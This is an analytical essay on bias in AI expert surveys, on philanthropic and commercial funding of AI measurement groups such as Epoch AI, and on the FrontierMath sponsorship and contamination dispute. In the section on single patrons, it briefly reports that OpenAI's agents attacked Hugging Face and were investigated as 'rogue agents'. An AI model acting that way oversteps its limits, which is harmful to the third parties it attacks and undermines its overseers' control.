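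### The charge of bias against AI Impacts

Some researchers believe AI Impacts' survey is biased too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their criticisms soon after the 2023 results came out. It pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds. Both have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Some researchers suspected this connection had influenced the questions.

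Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. He said that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would eventually exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it. He complained that the survey didn't say how AI would cause extinction, and that such vague speculation draws attention away from more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticised the choice of venues, which left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspected that busy senior researchers were less likely to reply.

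Some of these criticisms are about who answers. A commenter under Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts has a good reply. It asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than people, and only 10.3% chose the highest level, "a great deal". Among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a 15-minute survey to promote it, so campaigners on AI risk probably don't account for the 5%.

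AI Impacts also looked up the backgrounds of many people who hadn't replied. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. But only about one in ten of the researchers were women, so their lower response rate can't have changed the overall result much. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to reply, and those who did gave higher estimates of the risk. If they had replied at the same rate as everyone else, the survey's estimate of the risk would have been higher.

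This evidence is less useful against a different worry, that people refuse because they find the questions foolish. Dietterich is an example, and his opinion isn't in the data. A small, informal poll by AI Impacts suggested that perhaps 10% of non-respondents had stayed away because of their opinions, though Grace thinks that is too high. If 85% of invitees didn't respond, these refusers would be 8.5% of everyone invited. If all of them would have answered below 5%, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, the true median would be at about the 45th percentile of the recorded answers. AI Impacts reports that the answer at this percentile was still 5%. The result would change only if refusal were much more common than the poll suggests, or if the other non-respondents also held different views.

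The criticisms of what AI Impacts asks are harder to answer with data. Checking who took part can't show whether extinction deserved so much space in the survey. Nor can the random variants, since every version of the extinction question mentions extinction. In the London survey, few researchers brought it up themselves when asked for their greatest worry. The 5% figure is unchanged among respondents who rarely think about the subject, which shows that activists didn't produce the result. But it also shows that much of the result comes from people who have given the question little thought and may be making up a number on the spot. Dietterich said more generally that most respondents probably hadn't done a careful risk analysis.

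Grace replied in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a fair defence of the question, because people had often claimed that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, and testing that claim required asking researchers. But a survey that asks about extinction will also produce headlines about extinction. AI Impacts says that its respondents' forecasts are rough estimates and probably not very reliable. It recommends treating them as a reason for more careful research rather than acting on the exact numbers.

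AI Impacts argues that it has little reason to please its donors because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. It also spends much of its survey funding on paying respondents, to reduce bias, and Grace says it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on this and then introduce bias to satisfy donors. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that AI Impacts adjusts its results, but funders can influence the evidence without putting pressure on anyone. Donors who worry about extinction may readily pay for surveys that ask about it, which would also be consistent with money being easy to find. There would then be more such surveys, even if every one of them were honest.

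### The same test for the London survey

The London team deserves the same scrutiny. In an article on the website of Responsible AI UK, a research network, Karanam doesn't say who paid for the survey. Publication there is poor evidence that the network funded it, so any judgement about bias has to rest on the team's methods and stated views.

The London survey is more vulnerable to non-response bias than ESPAI. Its response rate was lower, it didn't pay respondents, and its published comparisons between respondents cover their opinions but don't test whether they resemble the people who didn't reply. Nobody has shown that this biased the 3% figure. But AI Impacts can cite specific checks on its own sample, while O'Donovan and his co-authors mainly point out that a similar survey had a similar response rate.

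O'Donovan and colleagues, the London team, write that the field of AI safety has given priority to "existential, long-term and speculative risks" over more immediate ones, and they present their 3% figure as a "corrective". Their question allows one worry per person, which suits a team that wants to show how varied researchers' concerns are, but it also makes any single unlikely danger look unimportant. AI Impacts, whose blog argues that AI could cause human extinction, asked everyone for a probability of it, which makes the danger hard to ignore. Each team chose the question that interested it, and both published their wording. Anyone who discounts ESPAI because of AI Impacts' outlook should discount the London survey for the same reason.

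### Percentages, odds and vote shares

The format of an answer can matter more than the subject of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an earlier study in which the institute asked people about the chance of human extinction by 2100. People who answered with a percentage gave a median of 5%. That was 750,000 times the median of 1 in 15 million given by people who answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning.

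The post mentions this result only briefly and doesn't say who the respondents were, so AI researchers might not react as strongly. The two versions also differed in more than format, since the lightning example may have encouraged people to think of tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale discourages them from going below 1%. An author of the institute's AI survey replied that the result mostly reflects the difficulty of measuring very small probabilities, not the ordinary effects of phrasing. That distinction makes little difference to anyone who uses the numbers, because a funder who multiplied each estimate by the size of the harm would reach very different conclusions from the two versions.

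ESPAI could have the same weakness, since it also asks for a probability of extinction. Some respondents who wrote 5% may have meant something like "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out". But this can't explain all the answers, because about a quarter of respondents in 2024 gave at least 25%, and few people would choose that number for a one-in-a-million event. The evidence that many researchers see a serious risk is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular median.

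The same forum post led the Forecasting Research Institute to correct a report on LEAP, its survey of AI experts. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to the end of 2030, and asked panel members to predict what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute had reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

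A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. An election forecaster might expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and give her a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panel member who was almost sure that progress would be slow might still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute's author initially defended the wording, arguing that predictions about other people's judgements can stand in for probabilities. After further criticism in November 2025, some of it from the blogger titotal, the institute changed the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The post recorded the correction on 2 December.

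The post also argued that the slow scenario assumed too much progress, which could have led panel members to raise their expectations. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. The institute's author replied that members could still choose it if progress was even slower, and that some people thought the scenario had already happened. By February 2026, METR's estimates for the best models had passed eight hours at a 50% success rate, although its tasks are tidier than most freelance work. At least for software, the slow scenario now looks less extreme than the critic thought. The scenario also includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes, so panel members may still disagree in 2030 about which description fits best.

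## Who pays the measurers

Some researchers distrusted AI Impacts' survey partly because Open Philanthropy had funded AI Impacts. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also pays for much of the other data on AI trends. It has supplied about 96% of the donations that Epoch AI lists and has given the Forecasting Research Institute more than $17 million.

Most of this money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion, mostly from the couple's fortune. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, their foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff and relies on a close working relationship with Coefficient. Coefficient's staff choose most of the grants and recommend them to Good Ventures, which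 funds them.

### Epoch's donors

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The table adds up the gifts listed in November 2026.

| Donor | Total given | Share of stated amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $47,845,707 | 95.6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $646,000 | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $600,000 | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $400,000 | 0.8% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | $200,000 | 0.4% |
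| Sentinel Bio | $165,000 | 0.3% |
| Girish Sastry | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Carl Shulman | $100,000 | 0.2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | Not stated | Unknown |

Almost half of Coefficient's total comes from one $22.7 million grant in October 2026. Epoch spent $5 million in 2025, so the grant would cover about four and a half years at that rate, though Epoch will probably grow. Without the grant, Coefficient's share would still be 92%.

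The sum leaves out gifts under $70,000, the unstated amount from Schmidt Sciences and everything Epoch earns from contracts. The missing gifts probably don't change Coefficient's share much. They would have to total about $3.1 million, more than all the other donors in the table gave combined, to bring it down to 90%. Contract income could change it more.

Epoch once gave a much lower figure. Meeri, a commenter on the charitable crowdfunding site Manifund, quoted Epoch's page there: "Roughly 75% of our funding comes from Open Philanthropy." The rest came from other donors and "service agreements". Meeri doubted the figure and complained that the page didn't mention money from AI companies.

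The two percentages can both be right, because the 75% is a share of all funding and the 96% is a share of listed gifts. By January 2025, around the time of Meeri's complaint, Open Philanthropy had given $13.2 million, or about 91% of the large gifts that Epoch now lists up to that date. If this was also 75% of all Epoch's funding, the total was $17.6 million, and about $3 million beyond the listed gifts came from contracts and small donations. That is plausible for an organisation nearly three years old with several paying clients, but the 75% may have referred to a single year. The share of all funding better indicates how badly Epoch would suffer if Coefficient stopped giving.

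Yearly totals are less reliable than the overall sum because sources can disagree on a grant's date. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) dates a two-year grant of $4,132,488 to February 2025, while Epoch lists the same amount under April 2024.

Epoch AI has tried to raise money from the public through Manifund, but received only $5,975 in five donations. Manifund's *Investigating and informing the public about the trajectory of AI* records that one donor praised Epoch's work at length but gave only "a token amount", explaining that other funders were better placed to judge this kind of work. People who can use the data for free have little reason to pay for it, so Epoch needs either a patron or customers.

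### Epoch's clients and investments

The table groups the clients and partners that Epoch lists. Epoch may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000, and it publishes no amounts, so some of the joint projects may have involved no payment.

| Type | Client or partner | Work |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies | OpenAI | Developing the FrontierMath benchmark (2024/25); a data audit and a verifier for unsolved problems (2026) |
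| | Google DeepMind | Joint report (2024/25); model evaluations (2025); testing an AI mathematics assistant (2026) |
| | xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| | Anthropic | Small pilot for a benchmark (2024) |
| | Blitzy | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Investment firms | Bridgewater Associates AIA Labs | Consultations (2025/26) |
| | Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on reinforcement learning (2025) |
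| Public bodies | EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| | UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024/25) |
| | UK Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) | Analysis of chip generations (2025) |
| Other research bodies | METR | Building a software engineering benchmark (2025) |
| | AI Index | Joint report on development costs; study of AI applications (2024/25) |
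| | EPRI, an electricity research institute | Joint report on the energy demand of AI training (2024/25) |

Epoch ranks models made by four of these clients (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic), so a large contract from any of them creates a conflict of interest. The risk with the investment firms is that useful findings stay private, because these firms gain from accurate figures and gain more if their competitors don't have them.

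Epoch AI aims to charge at least as much as an industry consultant and puts the profits into its public work. It also says that clients help it find more urgent and relevant projects. It wrote short private reports for ARIA and for Sentinel Bio, a funder concerned with biological risks, and published the data it had collected. This benefits the public, which gets data that someone else paid for, but the client still picks the subject. In June 2025 Epoch was considering testing AI companies' models before release, but it worried that confidentiality agreements would stop it from sharing what it learned.

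Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. It expects these shares to rise when AI is advancing quickly, which would give it more money when it thinks its work matters most. It doesn't publish which companies it invests in or the amounts.

Epoch's holdings give it a financial interest in optimism about AI, because its figures on chips and data centres reach investors. The incentive is probably weak, since a single Epoch article is unlikely to move the share price of a company as large as Nvidia. A more practical concern is that Epoch sometimes knows a finding before the market does. Epoch could address most of this by publishing its holdings and a rule against trading ahead of its own reports.

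### The other measurers

AI Impacts is much smaller. Open Philanthropy lists six grants to it between 2016 and 2023, totalling $1,511,893. The first was for $32,000 and the largest, for general support in 2023, was for $620,000. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support* (2022) notes that the 2020 grant of $50,000 went through MIRI. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records $345,000 for the expert survey, so the donor chose to fund the survey itself as well as the organisation. The 2023 general support grant was for two years and would have run out around 2025, and Open Philanthropy's list shows no later grants.

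Open Philanthropy has given the Forecasting Research Institute four sets of grants worth about $17.6 million in total. The largest, described in *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025), is $10,080,000 over three years. An earlier $6,305,675 was meant to make forecasting more useful for public policy and, in Open Philanthropy's words, to "reduce existential risk". Another $1,071,000 was for setting up a panel of AI experts, apparently the one that became LEAP, and $100,000 was for testing how well language models forecast. These figures leave out the institute's other donors, so they don't show what share of its budget comes from Open Philanthropy.

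METR names a wider range of supporters. Its first large institutional funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. METR said in *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) that it would use the money to assess whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents, while RAND concentrated on their potential for misuse. METR also lists the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, among others. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. Coefficient isn't among the donors METR names. METR doesn't publish amounts, so outsiders can't calculate its largest donor's share as they can for Epoch.

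METR has tightened its rules on donations. In an earlier appeal, Barnes said that METR would accept gifts from employees of AI companies if they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR has since ruled out such gifts.

For the AI Index, Epoch's funding matters as much as Stanford's, because the index takes its data on notable models from Epoch.

A second opinion on AI trends may come from a source with the same funder. Open Philanthropy has also paid for research on AI trends at MIT. Coefficient is the main funder of the publication Transformer, which disclosed this in its article on the influence of AI donors.

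### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Several of Epoch's donors have invested in the companies it tracks. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first major funding round, worth $124 million. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose philanthropy includes Schmidt Sciences, also invested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes mainly Tallinn's money. If its gifts count as his, about 98% of the donations in Epoch's list come from sources whose main backers were early investors in Anthropic.

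The announcement shows who invested in 2021, but not whether they still hold their shares or have since given them to charity. Even a small holding could now be valuable, since a funding round in February 2026 valued Anthropic at $380 billion. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, now Meta, which also develops AI models. If he still holds Meta shares, he has an interest in a second company that Epoch measures.

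This overlap between donors and investors is older than Anthropic. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* (Campos and Schiff) begins the history with Peter Thiel, who was MIRI's lead donor when its founder introduced him to the founders of DeepMind. Thiel became DeepMind's first investor. Later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic while FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported work on AI risk (Fortune, 2025).

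The funders and the AI developers also have personal ties. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. He now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He no longer runs the grantmaker, and Alexander Berger has been its chief executive since 2023. The people who fund the measurements and the people who build the models have therefore known each other for years, though this doesn't give Anthropic any control over Epoch's grants.

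The financial connection may soon become more direct. If Anthropic's founders and staff give through Coefficient, then Epoch's main donor will be spending money that came from a company whose models Epoch ranks. All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued at about $37.8 billion in early 2026. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and a likely vehicle for much of this giving, though Berger told him, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation."

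METR's ban on donations from employees of frontier AI companies may not keep out all of their money. The ban covers donations "made by or at the direction of" these employees, but METR also accepts grants from pooled funds, such as Longview Philanthropy's, which combine many people's gifts. An Anthropic employee who gave to such a fund without choosing the recipient might not count as having directed the donation.

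These stakes give donors a reason to welcome evidence that AI is improving quickly, since it supports the value of their shares. Donors who fear an AI catastrophe may welcome the same evidence because it makes the problem look urgent.

### Influence without changing a number

A funder can influence the evidence most directly by paying for some questions and not others, but about 92% of Coefficient's money for Epoch came as general support, which Epoch can spend as it likes. The other $3.6 million was for particular purposes: $2.74 million for the public tracker of data centres, $600,000 for computing, $70,000 for improvements to FrontierMath and $188,558 for what Open Philanthropy called "worldview investigations" related to AI.

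Smaller funders and clients attach conditions more often. Sentinel Bio paid Epoch to track AI models used in biology, Sastry paid for research on robotics, and EPRI worked with Epoch on electricity. These are all reasonable subjects, but they are the ones the funders already cared about. Nobody with a comparable budget has asked Epoch to measure, for example, how often AI systems discriminate against job applicants. A policymaker who sees detailed charts of data centres and none of discrimination may conclude that computing power matters more, even though the difference in coverage is partly due to what funders chose to pay for.

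General support doesn't remove a funder's influence, because general grants end and grantees want new ones. An organisation that knows what its funder finds useful can choose its next project accordingly without being told to. Coefficient's interests are well known, since Muehlhauser has said publicly that it uses Epoch's reports in its timelines analysis.

Hiring is harder to trace than funding. When Epoch launched, it described a close collaboration with Open Philanthropy and named Tom Davidson, who worked there, as one of its two advisers. Campos and Schiff describe AI safety as a field with a strong common culture, shaped by a few early organisations and close to its major donors, and they report the criticism that it is a "near-monoculture". An article in Transformer called it unsurprising that many of the bodies that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who share a worldview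 with Anthropic's staff.

Epoch's staff are split over whether AI progress is good, but they could still all expect advanced AI to arrive soon and change the world. For an organisation that measures how fast AI is improving, such a shared expectation would matter more than the disagreement, because a team that included people who expected AI to have modest effects might choose different benchmarks or look harder for signs of a slowdown.

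Funding also decides which organisations exist. In its first year, Epoch had 13 staff, and its only funding was a $1.96 million grant from Open Philanthropy. Suppose ten groups with different outlooks want to measure AI progress, and a funder supports the two whose outlook it finds most sensible. Even if both groups were completely honest, the published evidence would lean towards the funder's view because the other eight never produced any.

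Critics have accused Coefficient of choosing badly in this way. *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* (TimothyTelleenLawton, 2025) summarises the view of Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure. He thinks that Moskovitz became more worried about his reputation around 2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what the grantmaker could support. A commenter on a post by lukeprog, which is Muehlhauser's username, thinks outsiders can no longer safely assume that a refusal reflects the staff's judgement of a project's value. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US claims that Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests and won't fund her group for that reason.

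Habryka and Elmore both run organisations that need donations, so they aren't neutral. Their complaints also concern advocacy and community projects more than measurement. Epoch's grants have grown since 2024, so donors' concerns about reputation evidently haven't hurt it. Those concerns may have helped, because an organisation that publishes data and takes no position on policy is safe for a cautious donor to support.

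### The case for a single patron

Epoch's main alternative to funding from Coefficient is the AI industry, but a company that pays for a benchmark or an evaluation is funding a ranking that includes its own product. Coefficient doesn't sell AI models, and most of its support for Epoch isn't tied to a specific project. It has also made grants lasting two or three years, which lets researchers start work that takes longer to produce results. This especially helps data collection, since a trend line is only useful if someone keeps measuring.

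Berger argues that philanthropists can move faster than governments and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. He told Smith that government AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had received $36 million from Coefficient the previous November. This is a fair example of philanthropy building expertise before governments did, but it is weaker support for philanthropic funding of trend measurement, where a national statistics office could do much of the routine work.

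Donations can also replace company money. Ryan Kidd, another commenter on Manifund, apparently argued that more donations would make Epoch less dependent on commercial partners. Meeri replied that Epoch had said it would keep working with OpenAI, and asked what evidence there was that it would do less of this work as it grew. Epoch took on further projects for OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026. It says it values clients' feedback as well as their fees, so more donations may not change its behaviour much. But with $22.7 million from Coefficient, it should at least be able to refuse a contract with bad terms.

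The disadvantages come from an unequal relationship. Coefficient has supplied almost all of Epoch's listed donations, while Epoch has received about 0.7% of the money Coefficient has given away. If Coefficient stopped funding it, Epoch would have to shrink or find customers quickly, with little effect on Coefficient's own work. A major donor can also disappear suddenly, as FTX did when it collapsed in 2022. Its Future Fund had promised grants to many nonprofits, and those that had counted on the money suffered badly.

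TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a newer version of this danger. If the next large donations come from shares in Anthropic and OpenAI, the money for examining AI companies will rise and fall with their valuations. TNW argues that a crash would cut the budget for scrutiny just as the need for it grew. That would be true if valuations fell because of high interest rates or competition while the models kept improving. If they fell because AI turned out to be less capable than investors had hoped, there would be less to worry about, and smaller budgets might be appropriate.

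Epoch also holds shares that should gain value when AI is advancing fast, and it treats this correlation as an advantage. However, it means Epoch's donations and investments could fall together, which is a poor arrangement for an organisation that wants to keep measuring through a downturn.

In an October 2025 post calling for more funders of AI safety, Coefficient admitted that it held "a concentrated share" of the philanthropic money and asked others to correct its blind spots. An additional donor would help trend measurement most if its views about AI differed from Coefficient's, even if it gave much less. A donor that agreed with Coefficient would protect Epoch against a sudden loss of money but would probably fund work on the same questions.

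### Evidence from medicine

Medical researchers have studied sponsorship far more thoroughly than anyone has in AI. The standard review is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* by Lundh and colleagues (2017), published by the health research network Cochrane. It combined 75 papers comparing drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely as others to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.19 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a drug favoured it, about 64% of the sponsored studies would be expected to report favourable results and 67% to reach favourable conclusions.

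Lundh and colleagues found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients to treatments at random or kept track of them afterwards, and the sponsored studies were better at hiding which treatment each patient had received. The bias must therefore have come from something these checks don't detect. A company could, for example, compare its drug with a weak dose of a competitor's, or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their own results less often. Careful methods and correct arithmetic are evidently not enough to rule out a sponsor's influence, which matters for any defence of Epoch based on its published code.

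The closest parallel in AI is a developer paying for a test of its own model, as in OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath and the evaluations for xAI and Google DeepMind. The medical findings are a good reason to want such contracts disclosed and to prefer tests that the developer didn't pay for.

They apply less well to Coefficient's grants. A drug company's revenue depends on getting one particular answer, but it is less clear which answer Coefficient would want about training compute. A growth rate of 5× a year might please a donor who holds AI shares or one who wants to show that AI is urgent. But Coefficient also uses the figures to plan its own grants, so an exaggerated rate would lead it to waste money. That gives it a stronger reason to want accuracy than a drug company has. It would be a mistake to use the ratio of 1.27 to discount Epoch's growth rates.

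No published study appears to have tested whether funding affects AI trend data. Such a study would be difficult because a handful of organisations produce most of the data and Coefficient supports several of them, whereas Lundh and colleagues could draw on large numbers of medical trials with many sponsors. Comparing estimates of algorithmic progress by funder wouldn't settle the question, because most of the differences between them come from definitions and there are far too few estimates to detect a bias of the size found in medicine.

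A better test would be to ask several teams with different funders to estimate the training compute of the same closed models, then compare their errors once the developers released the true figures. The developers would have to cooperate, and they have so far disclosed very little. The test would also detect only errors in the numbers, whereas Coefficient's grants are more likely to have affected which numbers Epoch and the others chose to collect.

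## Contracts and careers: FrontierMath and Mechanize

Two disputes at Epoch AI show how a client's contract or an employee's plans can damage trust in an organisation that measures AI trends. In 2024 Epoch built the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath for OpenAI without telling the public who was paying. In April 2025 an Epoch co-founder left with colleagues to start Mechanize, which aims to automate all work.

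A single case can show that something is possible and how it happened, but not how often it happens. Both disputes also became public because somebody complained, so they may not resemble contracts and departures that attracted no attention.

### How OpenAI's role stayed hidden

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems. Most would take a specialist several hours, and the hardest would take several days. Fortune (2025) noted that Epoch promised "new and unpublished" problems, so that no model could have been trained on them.

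Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes Epoch's contract with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. Epoch may test any model on them and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems or answers to anyone else. Epoch also needed permission to reveal that OpenAI was involved. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, didn't get permission in time, and published a paper that named no sponsor.

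Permission came shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with 2.0% for the best earlier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch added a line to its paper that day thanking OpenAI for its support, but didn't mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to the answers.

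In January 2025 a contributor to the benchmark objected publicly. The mathematicians who wrote the problems had signed agreements to keep them confidential, and most had assumed that only Epoch would use them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing where the money came from, and admitted that Epoch should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians.

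According to Epoch AI's later account, the contract allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, as long as it didn't name OpenAI. The contract explains why Epoch didn't name OpenAI, but not why many contributors didn't know any company was involved. Epoch said in June 2025 that it had told only the contributors who asked.

Epoch hid its sponsor from the public for about six weeks and took about a month longer to explain who owned the problems. This probably did little harm to readers of the November paper, since every model's score was still close to zero. The contributors had more reason to complain, because some might have refused to write problems for a company trying to build more capable AI, and they didn't get the chance to decide.

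### Whether o3's score was inflated

The secrecy about the sponsor made people suspicious of the 25% score, but it did not show that the score was inflated. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said in January that he personally believed the result but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

Epoch published that test on 18 April 2025, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*, soon after OpenAI released o3 to the public. The released model solved about 10% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model run code and organise its work. It may have let the model use more computing power on each problem. It also ran the model on an early set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290.

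The different problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the later set contained all of those problems and o3 had failed every new one, it would still have scored nearly 16%.

There is better evidence for the other two explanations. When OpenAI presented the result, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said it came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning the model used a lot of computing power while answering. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that Glazer later said OpenAI had let the model reason for far longer than users could let it. The released model may also have differed from the one OpenAI tested. *Nobody’s Perfect* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, described the public o3 as a different model from the one it had tested in December.

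Epoch's own settings may also have widened the gap. In November 2025 it raised the token limit per problem tenfold, to one million, because models kept running out, so its earlier tests must have allowed about 100,000.

OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December, and according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, it matched Epoch's 10%. None of this suggests that OpenAI invented the 25% result. But most people remembered the 25%, which came from a model running under conditions that no customer could buy. That score was roughly right for judging what AI could do in a laboratory with a large budget, but two and a half times too high for predicting what ordinary users would have in 2025.

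This gap could have arisen without a contract between OpenAI and Epoch, because developers often report results from their most expensive settings. The contract mattered because it let OpenAI run the benchmark itself. With most private benchmarks, a developer has to ask the owner for a score, and the owner knows which model it tested and how.

### Whether OpenAI's access spoiled the benchmark

A model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. Critics replied that Epoch should get this in writing. One contributor doubted that a written promise would help much, because nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the company had kept it.

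The promise also didn't cover using the problems to choose between methods. A developer can test many small experimental models on a benchmark and keep the changes that raise the score, which tunes its methods to the benchmark without training on the problems. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company hadn't used FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all. That would rule out both training on the problems and tuning to them for those two models, but it again relies on the company's word.

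Epoch's main protection is a holdout set, problems whose solutions it withholds from OpenAI. If a model does much better on the problems OpenAI can see in full than on the holdout set, something is probably wrong with the result. Besiroglu cited the set as a safeguard in January 2025, but Epoch's fuller statement shows that Epoch was still finalising its 50 problems, so OpenAI had announced o3's score before the check was ready.

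In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 much harder problems that OpenAI had also commissioned. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the exact access terms for the original version of the benchmark, excluding the few problems Epoch has made public.

| | Private problems | Problems OpenAI can see | Solutions OpenAI can see | Solutions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 | 53 |
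| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 | 20 |

The Tier 4 holdout is stricter because OpenAI can't read its 20 problems. OpenAI can read the 53 holdout problems in Tiers 1–3 and could pay mathematicians to solve them.

Epoch has compared results on the two groups of problems for several OpenAI models. The Tier 4 results for the two earlier models come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The GPT-5 Pro figures count problems the model solved at least once in two runs.

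| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch withholds them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

All three models did better on the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI couldn't see than on those it could, the opposite of what cheating would produce. GPT-5.4 Pro did 10 points worse on the withheld problems in Tiers 1–3, but Epoch says that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference is statistically significant.

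These results are good evidence against large-scale memorisation but weaker evidence against a small advantage, because the withheld Tier 4 problems may be easier. If so, even a model with no inside information would do better on them, which could hide a modest benefit from OpenAI's access. Epoch could test for this by publishing the same split for models from Anthropic and Google. If Claude did better on the withheld problems than on the rest by a much larger margin than GPT did, OpenAI's access would probably be helping its models on the rest.

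The arrangement has also harmed the benchmark. Sevilla admitted in June 2025 that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence in FrontierMath results for OpenAI models". Even if OpenAI never misused a problem, this loss of confidence matters because a benchmark is useful only if people accept its results.

### Errors in the problems

On 12 June 2026 Epoch released a second version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. These errors are the benchmark's largest known fault, and they are unrelated to cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes.

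| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected | Problems left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% | 43 |

Epoch had already found a few errors in January 2026. Its grading program for one Tier 4 problem had marked correct answers wrong. Another problem itself contained an error. For a third, from the public set, several models had correctly solved the problem as written, but Epoch's answer was for the version its author had intended.

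Errors like these lower the scores of strong models most, because a weak model would have failed the problem anyway. They also limit the highest score a model can reach, so progress could seem to slow when models had in fact run out of problems with correct answers. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board and left the rankings broadly similar. People who used FrontierMath to compare models were therefore less misled than those who used it to judge how good the models were.

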